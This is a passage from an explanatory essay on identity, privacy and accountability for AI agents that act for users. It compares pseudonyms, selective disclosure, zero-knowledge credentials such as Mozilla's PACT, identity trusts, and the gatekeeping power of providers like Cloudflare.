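The airline would see the same pseudonym on every visit, so it could remember Maya's preferences or block her agent after a fraud. The pharmacy would see a different pseudonym, and neither company could work out the other's without *k*.

This preserves oversight within each service but weakens it across services. If a faulty agent spams ten forums, the ten complaints will each give a different pseudonym. The deployer can tell that they concern the same agent only if it keeps *k* or a list of the pseudonyms, and either one would also let it track Maya across services.

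Separate names also give little protection if the requests are distinctive. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that publicly available language models can link pseudonymous accounts to each other, or to real people, from what they post. Agents' requests may be just as easy to match, since those to the airline and the recruitment site both mention Edinburgh on Tuesday. A shared payment card or delivery address would make matching even easier.

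### Proving a fact without giving a name

The agent can also limit what it discloses. In a simple version of selective disclosure, an issuer hashes each fact about Maya, such as her name or date of birth, together with a random number, then signs the list of hashes. To prove her date of birth, the agent reveals only that date and its random number, and the service checks that they produce a hash on the signed list. Without the random number, anyone who saw the list could find her date of birth by hashing each of the about 36,500 dates in a century.

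This version has a flaw. If the agent shows the same signed list everywhere, services can use the list itself as a tracking identifier.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. The agent's software proves that it holds a validly signed credential meeting some condition, without showing the credential, and produces a new proof each time. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) gives two examples: proving that a user is at least 18 and proving that a user isn't on a sanctions list. Otsuka and colleagues add that such proofs can stop services from linking an agent's visits. A shop could check that an adult had authorised a purchase without learning who the adult was.

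But a service that can't recognise a visitor can't easily punish it either. Mozilla's *PACT* (2026) describes a partial solution that Mozilla is designing with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others:

1. An "Anchor", such as a VPN company with paying subscribers, gives Maya's software some endorsement tokens.
2. The software spends one at a "Moderator", which may be the website itself. The Moderator learns only that the token came from one of the Anchors it trusts, and issues a credential containing a hidden counter.
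3. On each visit, the software proves that the counter is high enough. The Moderator can raise or lower the counter without seeing its value.
4. To withdraw access, the Moderator refuses to return an updated credential.

Maya's agent could carry her credential, or the company running it could act as an Anchor for its own agents. The site could then cut off an agent that was overloading it without learning whose agent it was. The design still needs detailed specifications and security analysis.

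Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that their related proposal, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), doesn't support auditing a particular bot and only partly supports lists of banned ones, though it does support limits on each bot's requests and conditions on who may enter. They also warn that anonymity makes patterns of misuse harder to detect, and that a bot could obtain several credentials if registration were cheap. A site that acts as its own Anchor could also break the anonymity by secretly using a different key for each user.

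| Design | What overseers can still do | What becomes harder | Who can find the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One identifier everywhere | Link incidents and ban an agent across services | Little, as long as people use it | The issuer, and anyone who learns the name once |
| A pseudonym for each service | Investigate and block within one service | Spotting the same agent elsewhere | Whoever keeps the secret or the list |
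| Selected facts | Check age, authority or spending limits | Finding the user after harm | Usually the issuer, if it can match the credential to its records |
| Zero-knowledge proof with a hidden counter | Check conditions, limit use and withdraw access | Audits, named bans and compensation | Nobody, unless the design adds a way |

### Who can reverse a pseudonym

The solvent supplier couldn't accept a completely anonymous order on credit, because it would have nobody to bill. It could accept a pseudonym if somebody else could identify the person behind it under agreed conditions, as with a car number plate.

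SpruceID's *Who Sent This Agent?* suggests using "identity trusts", such as banks or independent organisations, that would know who was behind each agent and reveal it only in response to a lawful request. SpruceID, which sells identity systems to governments, warns against letting one government agency both issue the credentials and run the system that processes them, because the agency could then see every transaction.

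Separating these jobs helps, but a trust is still a target for hackers and for any government that can change the law. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes the underlying problem as having to choose only two of decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. Combining anonymity with accountability requires somebody to make and enforce rules, and users have to trust that party.

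State control is the most serious version of this danger. If a licensing body had to certify that a personal agent was safe, it might ask to inspect the agent's instructions and memory, which could reveal its user's illnesses, travel plans and relationships. A government that controlled the licensing body could watch its critics and revoke the licenses of the agents they depended on. Even a well-designed court procedure offers little protection where the courts aren't independent.

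One reply is to require IDs only for agents that act for businesses and governments, and to keep personal agents' records private unless a court orders disclosure. This would protect Maya, but a fraudster could describe a scam agent as a personal one. Chan and colleagues would instead ask for IDs mainly where agents can do the most damage. Maya's agent could then search for flights anonymously but might need an ID to transfer £50,000.

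### Who decides which agents get in

A service that can identify an agent can also refuse it for bad reasons. Rescorla and Barnes give three examples: government sites could block bots that track police activity, housing sites those that look for discrimination, and shops those that compare prices. In the first two cases, identification would strengthen oversight of agents while weakening the public's oversight of powerful institutions.

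Writing for the OpenID Foundation, South warns of a "two-tiered web" in which identified agents get access while anonymous ones face restrictions. Chan and colleagues expect that people might then have no real choice but to accept IDs, whatever the privacy risks. They also worry that services could use the information in IDs to rank users and unfairly turn some away because they resemble people who have caused trouble.

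rud.is' *PACT* (2026), a critique of Mozilla and its partners' plan, explains how an optional token could become compulsory without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a site gets 1,000 visits, 20 of them abusive and none of those with a token. If 10% of the honest visitors have tokens, about 2% of visits without one are abusive. If 95% have them, the figure is 29%, and the site has a good reason to challenge everybody else. The honest visitors without tokens have done nothing differently.

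A company that checks identities for many sites has particular influence. About a fifth of all websites use Cloudflare, according to Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* lists ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as the first outside products the company accepted into its "signed agents" category. In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Nemethi (2025) supports signed requests but objects that Cloudflare's design lets the company decide who gets in.

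Cloudflare has since proposed a format for lists of agents' public keys that anyone can compile and any site can import. Sites could then technically do without Cloudflare's own list. Whether this reduces the company's influence depends on how many site owners choose a different list, and many will probably keep whatever their provider sets up.

People who run agents on their own computers have the most to lose. An Anchor might require a registered company or a block of network addresses, which a large deployer has and Maya doesn't. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which would give her an ID but might not get her agent admitted.

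Let's Encrypt worked for websites because a browser mainly needs to know that a site controls its domain name, which a free certificate can prove as well as an expensive one. A shop trying to limit abuse needs evidence that a visitor can't cheaply return under 1,000 names, and a free ID provides very little evidence of that.

Mozilla explains that if a Moderator can't see which Anchor vouched for a visitor, it has to give every newcomer the same initial access, at a level suited to the weakest Anchor it accepts. Suppose a paid subscription would justify 1,000 requests a day and a free ID only 20. If the Moderator accepts both, every newcomer starts at 20, so it has a reason to exclude the free issuer. Revealing the Anchor would allow separate limits, but the site would then know which visitors had used the free service. Newcomers can earn more access by behaving well, which helps frequent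 visitors more than one-time visitors.

### Overseeing the identity provider

Browser makers were able to punish DigiNotar by removing it from their lists of trusted certificate issuers, and public logs now expose false certificates. Cloudflare notes that nothing equivalent exists for the credentials visitors present to websites. rud.is would require many independent issuers, a way to appeal a refusal, and a promise not to penalise visitors without tokens. An identity trust could also publish how often it reveals users' names and who asks, so outsiders could notice a sudden increase.

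If sites can't see which issuer vouched for a visitor, they can't easily tell which issuer is careless. Mozilla suggests having each visitor supply the issuer's name encrypted, then using a joint computation that reveals only totals. A site could learn that one issuer's customers caused half the abuse it receives without learning which visitors they were.

Users can also avoid an ID scheme they don't trust. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) points out that an agent working in a customer's own browser may be indistinguishable from the customer. If Maya thinks an ID will expose her job search, she can use that kind of agent instead, and investigators lose the record the ID would have given them.

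A more private identity could therefore make more harm traceable. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of ordinary users accept a public identifier, and investigators can trace 95% of the harm those users' agents do by accident. That is about 48% of the accidental harm done by all ordinary users' agents. If 90% instead accept a pseudonym that only a court can reverse, and reversal works 80% of the time, investigators can trace 72%. Determined criminals would avoid both, so this applies mainly to faulty and hijacked agents.

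When an agent shows no ID, Loosemore recommends limiting the action itself, with spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo mistakes. If Maya's agent tries to buy a £900 ticket, the airline can ask her to approve it on her phone, even if it doesn't know an agent chose the flight.
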